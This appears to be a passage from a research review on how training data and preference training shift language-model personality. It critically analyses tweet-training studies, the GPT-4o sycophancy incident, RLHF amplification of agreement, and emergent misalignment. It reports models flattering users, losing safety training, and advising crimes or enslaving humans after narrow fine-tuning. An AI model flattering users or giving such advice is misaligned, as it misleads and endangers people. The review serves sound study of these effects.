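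The test may not have worked well on the starting model either, since models without instruction training failed the checks that Serapio-García and colleagues ran. Reversing the order of the options on the 1,000-item MPI moved the scores of GPT-2 XL, which also had no instruction training, about as much as a round of pretraining did here.

Other results suggest that the training somewhat weakened the model's general abilities. On the science and mathematics questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the starting model scored 53% and the variants scored between 46% and 52%. Training on court opinions lowered accuracy even on law questions, from 73.9% to 70.2%. A model that has become slightly worse at multiple-choice questions will probably also answer a personality questionnaire a little more randomly.

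Weakened safety training, at least, can't be the explanation, because this version of Llama never had any.

### Does sentence style explain the scores?

Wang and colleagues propose, more specifically, that five features of the training text each shape a trait. Text full of commands should make a model assertive, for example, and a varied vocabulary should make it imaginative. They measured these features in samples of 200,000 tokens from each text. They conclude that such features have a "causal link" to the traits, and propose choosing training text to engineer a model's personality.

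They don't report how well the features predict the traits across all the variants, but their figures are enough to work it out.

| Feature of the training text | Trait it should raise | Correlation across the 11 variants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sentences that are commands | Extraversion | −0.32 |
| Variety of vocabulary | Openness | −0.13 |
| Average sentence length | Conscientiousness | 0.34 |
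| Swings between positive and negative sentences | Neuroticism | −0.32 |
| "I", "we" and "you" rather than "it" and "they" | Agreeableness | 0.09 |

Three of the five correlations have the wrong sign. With eleven variants, a correlation has to reach about 0.60 to be significant, and none comes close.

The researchers explain the exceptions by combining features. The mixture of science preprints and mathematics has by far the most commands, at 12% of sentences, but its variant scored only 2.99 on extraversion. They argue that the cooperative "we" of mathematical writing made the model agreeable instead (3.14). The mixture of Stack Exchange and GitHub has even more personal pronouns, yet its variant has one of the lowest agreeableness scores, 2.88. The researchers attribute this to the frustrated tone of people correcting each other's code. But the mixture that includes Enron emails has just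 as many personal pronouns and nearly as much variation in tone, and its variant scored 3.08 on agreeableness.

Their account of conscientiousness has the same problem. They argue that long sentences make a model conscientious only when the vocabulary is repetitive. This fits law and philosophy (long sentences, repetitive vocabulary, a score of 3.30) and literature with Wikipedia (long sentences, varied vocabulary, a score of 2.93). It doesn't fit biomedical papers with Wikipedia, which has long sentences and the second most varied vocabulary of the eleven datasets. The model trained on it had the highest conscientiousness score, 3.46. With five features to combine and only eleven variants to explain, someone could probably find an explanation for most of them.

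Style could still affect trait scores. Testing this would require changing the style while keeping the subject the same, for instance by rewriting the same court opinions in short sentences and training several copies of the model on each version. The researchers note that they used a single base model.

### Tweets that made Llama look psychopathic

Xing and colleagues avoided some of these problems. They used a comparison text and four models, and ended each run with a short round of instruction training to give a model that had merely forgotten how to answer questions a chance to recover. On RULER, a test of finding information in long documents, Llama scored 29.6 after training on popular tweets alone and 71.8 after the instruction training was added.

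They were looking for an equivalent of "brain rot", the mental decline that people jokingly or seriously blame on trivial online content. Their main definition of junk was short, popular tweets, with under 30 tokens and over 500 interactions. The control tweets had more than 100 tokens and no more than 500 interactions. Each set contained 1.22 million tokens, less than 2% of what Wang and colleagues used, and the models trained on it three times. All four were already chat models, and the untreated versions used for comparison had the same extra round of instruction training.

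The personality test, TRAIT, covers the Big Five as well as narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate people). Scores run from 0 to 100. The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, by the share of popular short tweets in its training text.

| Trait | Untreated | 0% (control) | 20% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 2.2 | 39.7 | 39.3 | 29.4 | 74.1 | 75.7 |
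| Narcissism | 33.5 | 21.9 | 21.8 | 24.0 | 28.3 | 47.0 |
| Machiavellianism | 17.8 | 23.7 | 23.0 | 31.0 | 35.4 | 33.0 |
| Agreeableness | 75.6 | 75.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 | 66.8 | 64.3 |
| Extraversion | 26.4 | 44.3 | 44.5 | 38.5 | 45.8 | 54.1 |
| Neuroticism | 33.5 | 24.2 | 24.4 | 30.1 | 30.7 | 28.7 |
| Openness | 52.5 | 69.9 | 69.3 | 55.8 | 60.6 | 70.1 |
| Conscientiousness | 89.2 | 89.5 | 89.4 | 90.1 | 88.9 | 89.8 |

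Psychopathy changed the most, rising from 2.2 to 75.7 after training on popular tweets, which served as the junk text. Training on the control tweets also raised it, to 39.7, so about half of that increase occurred even without junk. The narcissism result is easier to interpret, because the popular tweets raised the score to 47 and the control tweets lowered it to 21.9.

A model answering at random would score about 50, because half of the options in a TRAIT question count as high on the trait. Llama's psychopathy score went well above 50 and its conscientiousness score stayed close to 90 throughout, so random answering doesn't explain these scores.

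If the popular tweets changed trait scores, a larger share of them should produce a larger change. Agreeableness fits this pattern, falling at every step, but psychopathy falls when the share rises from 20% to 50%, then more than doubles at 80%. Openness dips in the middle and returns to its starting score. The scores at 0% and 20% are nearly identical for all eight traits, which suggests either a threshold or some quirk of those two runs.

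The paper also gives two different sets of results for models trained on partly junk text. When half the text is junk, Llama's risk score on one safety test is 45.8 in one table and 68 in another. Either the numbers come from separate runs, in which case a second run can move a score by 22 points, or one of them is a mistake. So the bumps in the personality scores may not be effects of the training text.

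### A second definition of junk

Popularity and length don't directly measure a tweet's content, so Xing and colleagues also defined junk by content. GPT-4o-mini sorted tweets into high-quality ones and junk, which included conspiracy theories, clickbait, spam and posts that show off an enviable life. Its labels matched those of three human annotators 76% of the time.

This kind of junk affected Llama differently from the popular tweets. Psychopathy was again higher after junk than after the control tweets (46.1 against 25.8), but at 80% junk it was only 9.3. Narcissism was slightly lower after junk (20.9 against 24.2). Agreeableness was higher after junk (82 against 70.6), whereas the popular tweets had lowered it.

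The researchers looked for features of the tweets that might explain the results. Compared with the control tweets, the popular ones had about three times the negative sentiment, four times as many words like "I" and "me", and five times the anger. A model could learn to sound narcissistic or hostile from such text. But the content-based junk also scored higher than its control for toxicity, insults and anger, and the models trained on it became more agreeable. Xing and colleagues treat these features only as possible explanations, which seems right.

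### Did the other models change too?

The researchers summarise the four models with an effect size called Hedges' g. It divides the average difference between the junk and control versions by how much models differ within each group:

g = 0.87 × (junk average − control average) / s

Here s is the standard deviation of the models' scores within a group, pooled over both groups, and 0.87 corrects for having only four models in each. The researchers call effects above 0.3 non-trivial. The next table gives each model's score after training on popular short tweets minus its score after training on control tweets. The last two columns show the formula's results for the printed scores, for both definitions of junk.

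| Trait | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Qwen 3 4B | g, popular and short | g, junk by content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | +36.0 | +0.8 | +7.8 | +1.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Narcissism | +25.1 | −0.9 | +10.1 | +7.9 | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| Machiavellianism | +9.3 | −2.3 | −2.3 | +8.1 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| Agreeableness | −11.0 | −2.7 | −2.3 | −2.6 | −0.6 | 1.1 |
| Extraversion | +9.8 | −2.2 | +12.4 | +0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
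| Neuroticism | +4.5 | −4.5 | −5.4 | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Openness | +0.2 | −5.5 | +3.3 | +0.1 | −0.1 | 1.0 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.3 | +0.4 | −7.7 | −2.0 | −0.8 | 0.1 |

The large rise in psychopathy occurred almost entirely in Llama. The psychopathy score of Qwen 2.5 7B, a model of similar size, rose from 0.3 to 1.1. Qwen's Big Five scores moved by at most 5.5 points, a modest change that is more consistent with what Chen and colleagues found when they trained chat models on posts sorted by personality type.

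With four models in each group, the standard error of g is about 0.7, so none of these effects is clearly different from zero. The standard error formula makes the evidence look a little weaker than it is, because the same four models appear in both groups and each can be compared with itself. For example, agreeableness fell in all four models after training on popular tweets. But four models will all move in the same direction by chance one time in eight, so we should expect about two such cases in sixteen comparisons. There are four such cases, and in one of them agreeableness moved the other way, rising in every model after training on the content-based junk.

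### Learned hostility or weakened safety training?

If training on tweets weakened the models' earlier safety training, they could choose nastier options on TRAIT without having learned anything about personality from the tweets.

TRAIT's psychopathy questions are especially prone to this problem. *Alignment Pretraining* quotes one where a person asks whether it is okay to destroy Fatme's business as payback. Two of the answer options recommend a peaceful talk or better service to one's own customers, and two recommend hacking and malicious rumours. A model that has lost some of its safety training might well choose hacking or rumours, and TRAIT would score that as psychopathy.

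Llama did become less safe after further training. Xing and colleagues had GPT-4o rate its responses to harmful instructions from the AdvBench collection, with higher scores meaning more risk. Llama scored 61.4 before this training, 68 after training on control tweets and 88.8 after training on popular tweets. These three models ranked in the same order for psychopathy. Training on ordinary web pages raised the risk score to 75.2, and training on a random sample of tweets raised it to 83.1.

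The match is poor in the rest of the data, though. Llama's AdvBench score was 89 after the half-and-half mixture, as high as after pure junk, but its psychopathy score was only 29.4. With 80% content-based junk, its AdvBench score was 89.8 and its psychopathy score was 9.3. Across all ten versions of Llama trained on tweets, the correlation between psychopathy and AdvBench risk is about 0.05. With the other safety test, HH-RLHF, it is 0.47, which could easily arise by chance with only ten versions. So losing the habit of refusing doesn't seem to be enough to produce a high psychopathy score, though it may contribute.

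The Big Five scores offer another way to check whether training on tweets simply undoes the training that turns a model into an assistant. Han and colleagues compared models before and after assistant training and found that it tends to raise openness and agreeableness and lower neuroticism. Undoing it should have the opposite effects. After training on popular tweets, Llama's agreeableness did fall, from 75.6 to 64.3, but its openness rose from 52.5 to 70.1 and its neuroticism fell from 33.5 to 28.7. Two of the three traits therefore moved in the opposite direction from the one expected, though the comparison is rough because Han and colleagues used questionnaires in which models describe themselves.

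Before training on tweets, Qwen 3 4B scored 55.9 on agreeableness, 53.1 on conscientiousness and 48 on Machiavellianism, all close to what random choices would give. After training on popular tweets, it scored 79.2, 90.6 and 26.1, but the scores were much the same after control tweets, so the tweets' popularity doesn't explain the change. Its accuracy on easy school science questions also rose after the control tweets, from 68.1% to 75%. The untreated model probably had trouble with multiple-choice questions, which the extra training partly fixed.

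The control tweets differ from the popular ones in both length and popularity, and length may matter more for safety. When the researchers selected tweets by length alone, AdvBench risk was 28.6 points higher after training on short tweets than on long ones, compared with a gap of 6.4 points when they selected by popularity alone. They didn't report personality scores for these runs or for the runs on web pages and random tweets. Running TRAIT on those models would be an easy way to learn more. If training on web pages also raised psychopathy to around 40, the effect of the control tweets would look like ordinary damage from further training.

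To separate a learned trait from the effects of weakened safety training, a team could train one copy of Llama on hostile popular tweets and another on friendly tweets of the same length and popularity, then give both the same safety training again. If the copy trained on hostile tweets started refusing harmful requests but still chose the cruel options in everyday situations, weakened safety training would not explain those choices well.

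### What later training repaired

Xing and colleagues tried to reverse the damage to Llama with more instruction training, using up to 50,000 examples, and with more pretraining on clean web pages or control tweets. Instruction training worked best. But even after training on 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk contained, the best repaired model still scored 17.3 points lower on a reasoning test than the model that had not been trained on junk, 9 points lower on RULER and 17.4 points worse on AdvBench.

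They report results after repair only for those three tests, so the claim that the damage lasts applies only to reasoning, reading and safety. Nobody knows whether the higher narcissism and psychopathy scores would have survived repair. A follow-up with a 70-billion-weight Llama covered only school science questions, so it has no personality results either. Accuracy on the harder questions fell by about five points.

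The paper describes itself as a pilot study. Texas A&M Stories' *AI models can get brain rot, too* (2026), from the university where some of the researchers work, is less cautious, saying that the researchers "have determined" that models can get brain rot as humans do. Neither the tweet experiment nor the one by Wang and colleagues seems to have been independently replicated yet.

### Changing the text from the beginning

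Both experiments continued training a finished model on a little text. *Alignment Pretraining* instead trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, mostly ordinary web text. For one model, the researchers removed the roughly 9% of pretraining documents that discussed AI or portrayed other intelligent non-human entities negatively. For two others, they kept everything and added AI-written documents about AI systems that behave well or badly, which made up about 1% of the total.

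These changes clearly affected how the models acted in AI safety scenarios. The model trained on unfiltered text chose the bad action 45% of the time, compared with 31% for the model trained on filtered text. The models' Big Five scores on TRAIT differed only minimally. The filtered model's scores were closer to chance than the others'. The researchers suggest that this model had learned too little about how an AI system is supposed to behave, which mattered because every question described it as an AI system. Training on documents about well-behaved AI did lower psychopathy and Machiavellianism scores.

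Most of these personality differences disappeared after the usual assistant training, but the differences in the safety scenarios partly remained. The researchers trained only one model of each kind, at about $35,000 each, so their error bars cover variation between question wordings but not between training runs. They varied what the text said about AI, not what sort of people wrote it. Varying the writers' personalities as much might have a larger effect, but nobody has trained a model from scratch on such a corpus and measured its traits.

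## Do human preferences change a model's personality when no trait is named?

People can also shape a model without writing any of its training text, by choosing which of two replies they prefer. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how crowdworkers did this for a widely used dataset called HH-RLHF. They talked with a model and picked the more helpful of two replies at every turn. If such choices change a model's traits, that is implicit trait emergence, but it doesn't show what human text can do, because the model wrote both replies.

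There is good evidence that preference training can make a model more likely to agree with its users. The evidence that it changes Big Five scores is weaker, and in the most direct test, almost all of the change in scores happened before preference training began.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wanted the model's default personality to feel more intuitive and effective. Instead, the model became "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

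OpenAI first trains such a model on example replies and then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thinks the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

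OpenAI's standard tests of behaviour looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. None of the pre-launch tests specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem because, much like the new reward signal, it measured whether people liked the replies. On 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage, and the next day it began withdrawing the model completely, which took about 24 hours.

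OpenAI's update was not a controlled experiment, because it changed several things at once. OpenAI also described its diagnosis as an early assessment and published no trait scores from before and after the update. Finding out whether ratings can have this effect requires looking at what people choose.

### Do people reward agreement?

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had GPT-4 compare the replies in 15,000 HH-RLHF pairs on 23 features, such as truthfulness and how well a reply matched the user's beliefs. They then estimated how much each feature affected which reply people preferred. Matching the user's beliefs consistently had one of the largest effects, but no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6%. People also favored more truthful replies.

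The user may be right, so agreement isn't always a fault. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore judged both whether the user's claim was valid and how strongly each reply supported it. They compared HH-RLHF with Chatbot Arena, where visitors to a public website vote on replies from two models, and with Community Alignment, which has annotators in five countries. The last column leaves out ties.

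| Collection | Preferred reply agreed more | Agreed equally | Agreed less | More agreeable reply won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

People prefer agreement only slightly, and often most strongly when it is appropriate. In HH-RLHF, when the user made a valid factual claim, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one 14.5 percentage points more often than it was the less agreeable one. For invalid moral claims, the gap was 3.4 points. A model trained on many valid claims could still learn that agreement earns a reward, and then agree with invalid ones too.

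### How a small preference adds up

Preference training can turn a slight preference into a large change. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show that it amplifies any behaviour that is overrepresented among the highest-reward replies. In the simplest case, agreeing replies get a fixed bonus and are otherwise no better or worse than the rest. If raters choose the agreeing reply a share s of the time, a model trained all the way to the optimum has

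new odds of agreeing = old odds × (s/(1 − s))^(1/β)

where β is the DPO setting that controls how close the model stays to its starting copy. Suppose a model agrees with users' mistakes 10% of the time, and β is 0.1. If raters choose the agreeing reply 59% of the time, the odds grow 38-fold and the model ends up agreeing 81% of the time. At 52%, it agrees 20% of the time, and at 50% nothing changes. Real training usually stops well short of the optimum, so these figures illustrate the mechanism rather than predict results.

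Pairing a mixed set of student essays without labels corresponds to the 50% case, because the pushes towards and away from a trait roughly cancel out. When every pair rewards the same trait, the pushes add up. Human choices are less consistent than that, but if most of them keep favouring one side, there is still a net push.

A majority isn't always enough, though, because the strength of the preferences matters. Suppose raters favour agreement by 60 to 40 in nine comparisons, but reject it by 98 to 2 in a tenth, where agreeing would be dangerous. The reward depends on the average of the log-odds:

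(9 × 0.41 − 3.89)/10 ≈ −0.02

so it ends up slightly against agreement.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available reward models, which predict raters' choices, give higher scores to replies that agree with a user's wrong answer or to replies that correct it. For each question, the models scored 64 replies of each kind. Agreeing replies scored higher on average for about 30–40% of the questions, and correcting replies scored higher for the rest. Picking the best-scoring reply from a larger set made agreement more common on the first group of questions and rarer on the second.

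### A trait that doesn't show in the text

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found that preference pairs can change a trait even when neither reply displays it. They studied the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, whose developers publish its training data and a copy of the model from each training stage. The researchers asked 1,000 factual questions that the model initially answered correctly. A user then objected, for example by asking whether the model was sure, and the researchers counted how often it switched to a wrong answer. It switched 12% of the time after instruction tuning (supervised fine-tuning on example replies) and 32% after direct preference optimization (DPO).

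In nearly half of the DPO pairs, the chosen reply came from the larger of two Qwen models and the rejected reply came from the smaller. The larger model was 22.5 times as likely as the smaller one to give in to a user's objection. A model trained on these pairs alone gave in 35% of the time. When the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected replies, the rate fell to 0.6%.

Yet the chosen replies didn't agree with users more than the rejected ones (5.9% against 6.4%), and users corrected the model in almost none of the examples. Removing the 60,000 most suspicious pairs didn't help. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen replies alone caused less than half the increase that DPO did, so much of the effect came from the contrast between the two models.

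No people took part in this experiment. Models wrote the replies, and a fixed rule or another model chose between them. A similar test could use human text, though Rajput and colleagues didn't run one. A team could train a model on pairs of student essays, always choosing the one by a student high in openness over the one by a student low in openness, without labels. The strongest word cues in the essays would favour the expected side in about 59% of pairs, which is similar to the agreement in HH-RLHF. However, the model might learn the students' topics rather than their openness.

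### How much changes before preference training?

Most chat models go through instruction tuning before preference training, so comparing a raw model with a finished one can't show which stage changed its traits. *RealBehavior* (2023) compared personality scores across successive OpenAI models and attributed their high agreeableness and conscientiousness to reinforcement learning from human feedback, but it didn't test the stages separately.

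*Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, the paper that introduced the TRAIT test, measured the effects of instruction tuning and DPO separately. It tested Llama 2 7B, then Tülu 2, an instruction-tuned version of it, and then that version after DPO on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. TRAIT scores run from 0 to 100.

| Trait | Change from instruction tuning | Change from DPO |
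|---|---|---|
| Openness | −8.2 | −0.1 |
| Conscientiousness | +10.4 | −0.8 |
| Extraversion | −22.9 | +1.6 |
| Agreeableness | +22.9 | +0.6 |
| Neuroticism | −16.5 | +2.7 |

Instruction tuning moved the five scores by an average of 16 points, and DPO then moved them by about one. Some of the 16-point change may have come from the model learning to answer multiple-choice questions, but that can't explain why DPO changed the scores so little.

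To explain the changes, the researchers used a classifier to count how much of the training text showed high and low levels of each trait. For seven of the eight traits that TRAIT measures, the imbalance in the instruction data matched the direction of the change. The UltraFeedback data was almost perfectly balanced, and its tiny imbalances matched the direction of the DPO changes for only two traits, so those changes look like noise. The result comes from one model, and an AI model rather than people rated the UltraFeedback replies, so it doesn't rule out a larger effect from human choices.

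Han and colleagues' before-and-after comparison doesn't separate the two stages. Its results match TRAIT's for agreeableness and neuroticism but not for openness. The difference may arise because the comparison relied on models' self-descriptions. Post-training may also widen the gap between self-description and behaviour. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) compared raw and instruction-tuned versions of the same models. The average correlation between their questionnaire traits and the traits in their behaviour fell from 0.53 in the raw versions to 0.28 in the tuned ones.

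Research on related qualities also suggests that instruction tuning does more to set a model's character than preference training does. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that instruction tuning largely determines a model's values, and that common preference datasets barely change them because the chosen and rejected replies express similar values. Preference training did shift the model when the researchers made pairs with a wider gap in values. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026), DPO mostly enlarged persona effects already present after instruction tuning, by a factor of 1.8 in OLMo 3. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) followed narrower quirks that Tülu 3 had learned in instruction tuning and found that DPO strengthened some and weakened others, with no clear pattern.

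### When raters disagree

If a trait changes because raters have a consistent preference, disagreement between raters should weaken the effect. Groups of raters can disagree a lot. When a user made an invalid moral claim, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 percentage points, while Community Alignment annotators favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the difference comes partly from the task. A visitor to a website may pick the reply they personally like, while an annotator in a study of values may judge more carefully.

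A model trained on Community Alignment should therefore become less sycophantic than one trained on Chatbot Arena. Bhattacharjee and colleagues analysed the choices but didn't train models on them to test this.

Blank and colleagues ran the closest test, using a variety of AI models instead of a variety of raters. In another part of the OLMo 3 data, GPT-4.1 chose between replies from 23 models, so the chosen and rejected replies differed less consistently. Training on that part alone raised sycophancy less than half as much as training on the full data. Tülu 3's original DPO data also drew on many models, and training on it slightly lowered the model's sycophancy rate. When the researchers replaced those replies with ones from the large and small Qwen models, DPO more than doubled the rate. These results fit the prediction, but the datasets differed in which models wrote the replies as well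 as in how consistent the contrast was.

Raters can also disagree about a topic while rewarding the same manner. If one rater thinks a tax is fair and another thinks it is unfair, each may choose the reply that takes their side. Their opinions cancel out, but both choices reward agreement with the rater. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this effect is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies, as in Chatbot Arena.

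### Choosing between human texts

Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, used preference data from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where people both answer the questions and vote on the answers. They fine-tuned a Qwen and a Llama model on answers from each site, then ran DPO on pairs of those answers.

DPO made the models better at predicting which answers voters preferred. But in all four combinations of model and site, it made them worse at predicting new human answers, and the answers they wrote became less like human ones. The models learned what voters like rather than how voters write, and people may like an answer they would never write themselves. So even if extraverts did all the voting, the model wouldn't necessarily become more extraverted.

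Plain supervised fine-tuning on the human answers made the models write most like people. It brought their answers closer to the human ones in length and in how much answers to the same question varied. Yuan and colleagues didn't measure personality, and they point out that matching a population doesn't mean behaving like any one person in it.

In *HAL*, Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026) used human-likeness as the preference. They started with 557 Turing-test games, in which a judge talks to a person and an AI and guesses which is which. GPT-5 listed clues that separated the two, and the researchers reduced them to a weighted score with 16 items. Brief, casual replies raised the score most, followed by small typos. Playful humour and natural follow-up questions lowered it once the other items were taken into account.

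GPT-5 then scored machine-written conversations about medical visits, and the researchers used DPO on 7,175 pairs to train seven models to favour the higher-scoring conversations. The models' scores rose, and people more often judged a trained model to be human-like. In the 14-billion-weight Qwen model that the researchers examined closely, the biggest change was a shift towards brief, casual replies, and scores on several items became less varied. This shows that preference training can change a model's manner. Hasan and colleagues didn't give the models a personality test, so their result doesn't show whether saying little and asking few questions, which might seem introverted, reflects a change in the Big Five traits.

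### Can raters' choices produce a chosen profile?

Ordinary preference data is a poor way to give a model a personality profile chosen in advance. A group of raters shifts each trait in at most one direction overall, so their choices favour one profile out of 32, and the researcher doesn't decide which. People picking the more helpful reply are unlikely to consistently choose careless or anxious ones.

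A researcher can change what the judge rewards without naming a trait to the model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did this with an AI judge and 20 values, including empathy and social harmony, that tended to make it favour sycophantic replies. For each value, they wrote a pair of grading rules, one emphasising it and one suppressing it, and used them to train a three-billion-weight Llama model. After 1,000 training steps, training with the emphasising rules produced inappropriate agreement 2.95 percentage points more often than training with the suppressing rules. A developer who asked for empathy would therefore have got some unwanted agreement as well.

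To train a specific trait directly, someone has to choose pairs of replies that differ in it, as Li and colleagues did with replies from opposite ends of each trait. The target is then set by the researcher's selection rather than by general human preferences. Training a full profile would require pairs that contrast consistently on all five traits at once, and a test of whether changing one trait changes the others. None of these preference experiments attempted that, so they suggest that preference training can change the qualities raters happen to reward, but not that it can control a whole personality.

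## Do answers to questions change a model's character more than documents do?

The clearest case of a model's character changing broadly when the training examples neither name a trait nor describe a character comes from training on bad answers. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with a reply containing insecure code. The model then gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to code and argued for enslaving humans. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment ("misaligned" means roughly hostile to human interests).

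Most of the experiments in which narrow training changed a model this much used replies written by language models. The effect mostly disappeared when researchers tried human text, so ordinary writing may not shift a model's personality as much.

### From bad car advice to crime

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) extended the result from code to advice. The OpenAI team had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, car maintenance and maths. GPT-4o then gave each question three answers, one correct, one obviously wrong and one subtly wrong. The team trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers and tested the copies on 44 prompts designed to bring out bad behaviour. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical.

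Training GPT-4o on any of the sets of wrong answers made it misaligned, but training it on the sets of correct answers never did. When a user asked how to make money quickly, the copy trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

A version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests changed about as much as ordinary GPT-4o. Emergent misalignment therefore can't just be the result of safety training wearing off, though that could still explain some of the changes in models trained on tweets.

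The effect also occurs when a model is trained on answers it wrote itself rather than on someone else's text. In another experiment, a grader rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before it replies, for giving inaccurate answers. It also became misaligned, and in its written reasoning it sometimes referred to playing a different character, such as a "bad boy".

### Persona features

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find out what had changed inside GPT-4o. This program breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, many of which respond to a recognisable theme. The researchers picked the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most after training on bad answers. They strengthened each one and watched how GPT-4o's behaviour changed.

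Ten features had the strongest control over misalignment. The most powerful, which the researchers call the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned copies behave better. Several of the other features are active on sarcasm.

These results fit the persona selection model, in which training strengthens characters that a language model learned to imitate during pretraining. On this account, training on bad car advice would strengthen a malicious character, and the language model would then behave badly on other subjects too.

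The change is also easy to reverse. After the copy trained on insecure code was trained on between 120 and 200 examples of secure code (the paper gives both numbers), its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. The same number of training steps on correct health advice lowered it to 0.5%. On a wider set of tests, however, some kinds of bad behaviour didn't fully return to their original level.

### Can human-written documents do the same?

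If models learn these characters during pretraining, they must learn much of them from human writing. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) asked whether further training on such writing could bring the characters out.

The researchers used four openly available models with 7 to 27 billion weights. Training on bad medical, legal or security advice written by another model made 17–35% of the models' answers misaligned. Training on good advice in the same subjects made at most 0.4% misaligned. The researchers then looked for persona features and found 25 that could cause misalignment when strengthened. Strengthening one of them, in Gemma 3 27B, made 62% of the answers misaligned. Strengthening features picked at random from those that had shifted most almost never caused misalignment.

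Next, the researchers looked for what kind of text activates these features. The models' own pretraining data is secret, so the researchers used a million web pages from an open collection, spread evenly over 24 topics. For each feature, they ranked the pages by its average activity. The top pages included descriptions of villains on fan sites, first-person accounts of abuse, and opinion posts full of mockery. Some features responded to tone more than subject. For example, the pages that activated the sarcasm features most had little in common except irony.

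For three features, the researchers turned high-ranking pages into training sets of up to 1,000 examples. In the human version, each page served as the answer to a question written by a language model, and GPT-4o-mini removed menus, adverts and other clutter with instructions to preserve the content and tone. In the synthetic version, GPT-4o-mini wrote a new question and answer inspired by each page. The researchers also made both versions from randomly chosen pages.

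The trained models were tested on eight open-ended questions, and GPT-4o-mini judged at least 30 answers to each. The table shows results for the two Gemma models at the same learning rate. The first four rows are for 1,000 examples, and the last is for 5,400.

| Training text | Gemma 2 9B: misaligned | Gemma 2 9B: incoherent | Gemma 3 27B: misaligned | Gemma 3 27B: incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
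| Human text, selected pages | 2.3% | 73.3% | 4.6% | 32.1% |
| Human text, random pages | 3.8% | 66.3% | 1.7% | 37.1% |
| Synthetic answers, selected pages | 6.3% | 16.3% | 10.4% | 9.6% |
| Synthetic answers, random pages | 3.8% | 9.2% | 4.0% | 8.8% |
| Bad medical advice | 27.5% | 7.1% | 35.0% | 5.4% |

The human text mainly made the models incoherent. Only two of the twelve runs on selected pages, which also included Llama 3.1 8B, kept incoherent answers below 10%, and in those two fewer than 1% of answers were misaligned. Training on the pages without tidying them was worse, and the answers often read like web pages.

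The synthetic answers had a clearer effect, which came partly from the content of the pages they were based on. Across both Gemma models and two learning rates, the odds of a misaligned answer were 2.3 times as high after training on answers based on selected pages as on answers based on random ones. The effect also appeared when the pages were selected using a different model's features. After Gemma 2 was trained on answers based on pages that had activated a feature in Gemma 3, 10.8% of its answers were misaligned.

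These numbers are less certain than they look because the researchers trained one model per condition, and thirty answers to the same question are far from independent. The 10.4% for Gemma 3 is 25 misaligned answers out of 240, which could in principle all be answers to one question. The effect was also much weaker than the effect of bad medical advice, though the medical training set was over five times as large.

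Incoherence makes the results for human text especially hard to interpret, because an answer has to be reasonably coherent to count as misaligned. When 73% of Gemma 2's answers are incoherent, at most 27% can be misaligned. If we count only the coherent answers, the rate after training on selected human text is

2.3 / (100 − 73.3) ≈ 8.6%

compared with 7.5% after training on the synthetic answers. For Gemma 3, the figures are 6.7% and 11.5%. Human text may therefore have affected Gemma 2 more than the table suggests. But the villains and bullies in the selected pages don't seem to be the reason, because random pages gave an even higher rate in Gemma 2, 11.1%.

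### Format, voice or authorship?

A question-and-reply format isn't enough on its own, since both the human and the synthetic versions had it. The synthetic replies were written to answer their questions and had the phrasing of a language model. The human replies were web pages written for other readers, and a model made up the questions afterwards. Vetter and colleagues leave open which of these differences mattered.

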